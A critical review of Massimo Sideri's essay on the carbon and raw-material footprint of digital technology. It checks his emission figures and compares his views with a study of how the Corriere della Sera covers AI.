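Sideri's essay "E-mail volant, CO2 manet" makes a good case against treating digital technology as if it had no physical footprint. It appeared in *Trasformazioni digitali* (2023), an issue of the magazine Civiltà delle Macchine on digital change. The title, which means "emails fly away, carbon dioxide remains", adapts a Latin proverb about speech and writing. The essay covers digital technology in general, but AI depends on the same data centres and many of the same materials.

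Sideri writes that the scientific answer to whether the internet pollutes is yes, as with everything people do, but that the intelligent answer depends on what physical activity it has replaced. A video call that replaces a long business trip is good for the planet, but eight hours of calls a day, plus emails and attachments, may not be better than taking the metro to an office in the same city. He admits that the overall balance is hard to calculate.

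His figures for email emissions do not match. He cites a Lancaster University estimate of 0.3 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for an average email, but also says that Britain would save 16,443 tonnes a year if everyone sent one fewer email a day. At 0.3 grams per email, 67 million people would save only about 7,300 tonnes. Either amount is a tiny fraction of Britain's emissions of around 400 million tonnes a year.

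The numbers for video calls are further apart. Sideri compares half an hour on Zoom to a long email sent to a hundred people, which would come to 30 grams at the average he gives per email. He then cites the consulting firm Capgemini's figure of one kilogram per hour, or 500 grams for the same half hour. A long email accounts for more grams than an average one, but it would need to account for more than sixteen times as many for the two figures to match.

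He also writes that the technology industry produces about 3% of global emissions and that some estimates put its share at up to a fifth by 2040. The paper in his footnote, by Lotfi Belkhir and Ahmed Elmeligi, gave a lower figure for 2040, a little over 14% of the world's 2016 emissions.

The second half of the essay, on raw materials, is stronger. Sideri points out that music can become a computer file but steel and glass can't, because making them takes very high temperatures. The digital and green transitions also need minerals that Europe mostly imports. The European Commission listed 14 critical raw materials in 2011 and 30 in the later list he uses. According to the International Energy Agency figures he quotes, an electric car needs about six times the critical minerals of a conventional one. China does dominate rare earths, but Sideri overstates its position when he says it has 90%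 of the mines, since that figure is closer to its share of refining.

The essay begins with Calvino's advice to young people to learn poems by heart and practise difficult calculations. Sideri uses this advice to argue for combining disciplines, though its link to cobalt and lithium is loose. A passage from the lecture on lightness in *Six Memos* would have served him better. In it, Calvino observed that weightless software directs heavy hardware but can act only through it. The Calvino method is most useful here because the image of an empty knight leaves out the hardware.

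### His views beside the Corriere's coverage

Sideri's books and essay contain little on how governments should regulate AI or limit the power of the companies that make it. His signed columns in the Corriere may include his views on this, but only subscribers can read the newspaper's archive, and his columns on AI are hard to find elsewhere.

There is better evidence about the Corriere as a whole. *La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA in Italia* (Carrer and Chiusi, 2026), a study for the digital-rights organisation Hermes Center, examined how four Italian dailies covered AI. Its Corriere sample was 200 items that discussed or mentioned AI between 1 May and 3 July 2024, when the European Union gave final approval to its AI Act. Economy sections carried 38% of the items, general news 24.5%, and culture and entertainment 21.5%. Nearly a tenth were about festivals, conferences and similar events,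 often with Corriere journalists taking part or the newspaper as a partner.

Carrer and Chiusi found that the Corriere usually presented AI's benefits as real and its risks as merely possible. One interview, for example, included a promise of 300,000 new jobs and €80 billion in extra national income. The risks were more often philosophical, such as the loss of human creativity or the arrival of a superintelligence. Deepfake scams and copyright were exceptions. Only one item dealt with the flaws of emotion-recognition systems, and there was no critical coverage of police or border authorities using AI.

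The study has limits, most of which it acknowledges. It covers two months of the printed newspaper and leaves out supplements and online articles, so it could not have included a magazine like Corriere Innovazione. Deciding how an article frames its subject also takes judgement, and Chiusi has written critical books about Elon Musk and automated border control. The chapter on the Corriere doesn't name Sideri, and its findings may not apply to him.

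On jobs, though, his view is close to the newspaper's usual line. Carrer and Chiusi found that the Corriere treated AI mainly as a challenge for training and skills, and less as a cause of unemployment. Sideri told Morning Future much the same about innovation in general. He has also called for innovation to be governed. Contributors to the Corriere often asked for rules too, but said little about the AI Act that Europe was adopting.

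The descriptions of the two AI books partly follow the pattern on risk as well. The benefits in *Il cavaliere artificiale* are concrete, such as help with medical diagnoses, while *Il visconte cibernetico* raises the danger as a question about humanity's existence. Publishers write such descriptions to sell books, so they are weak evidence of what the books say.

Sideri differs from the Corriere over Silicon Valley, at least in emphasis. The companies the newspaper mentioned most were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, whereas Sideri told Morning Future that he would rather hear about scientists starting companies in Italy. They differ most over the environment. Only four of the 200 items mentioned AI's environmental impact, and none went into detail. The year before, Sideri had written four pages for another publication on the physical impact of digital technology.
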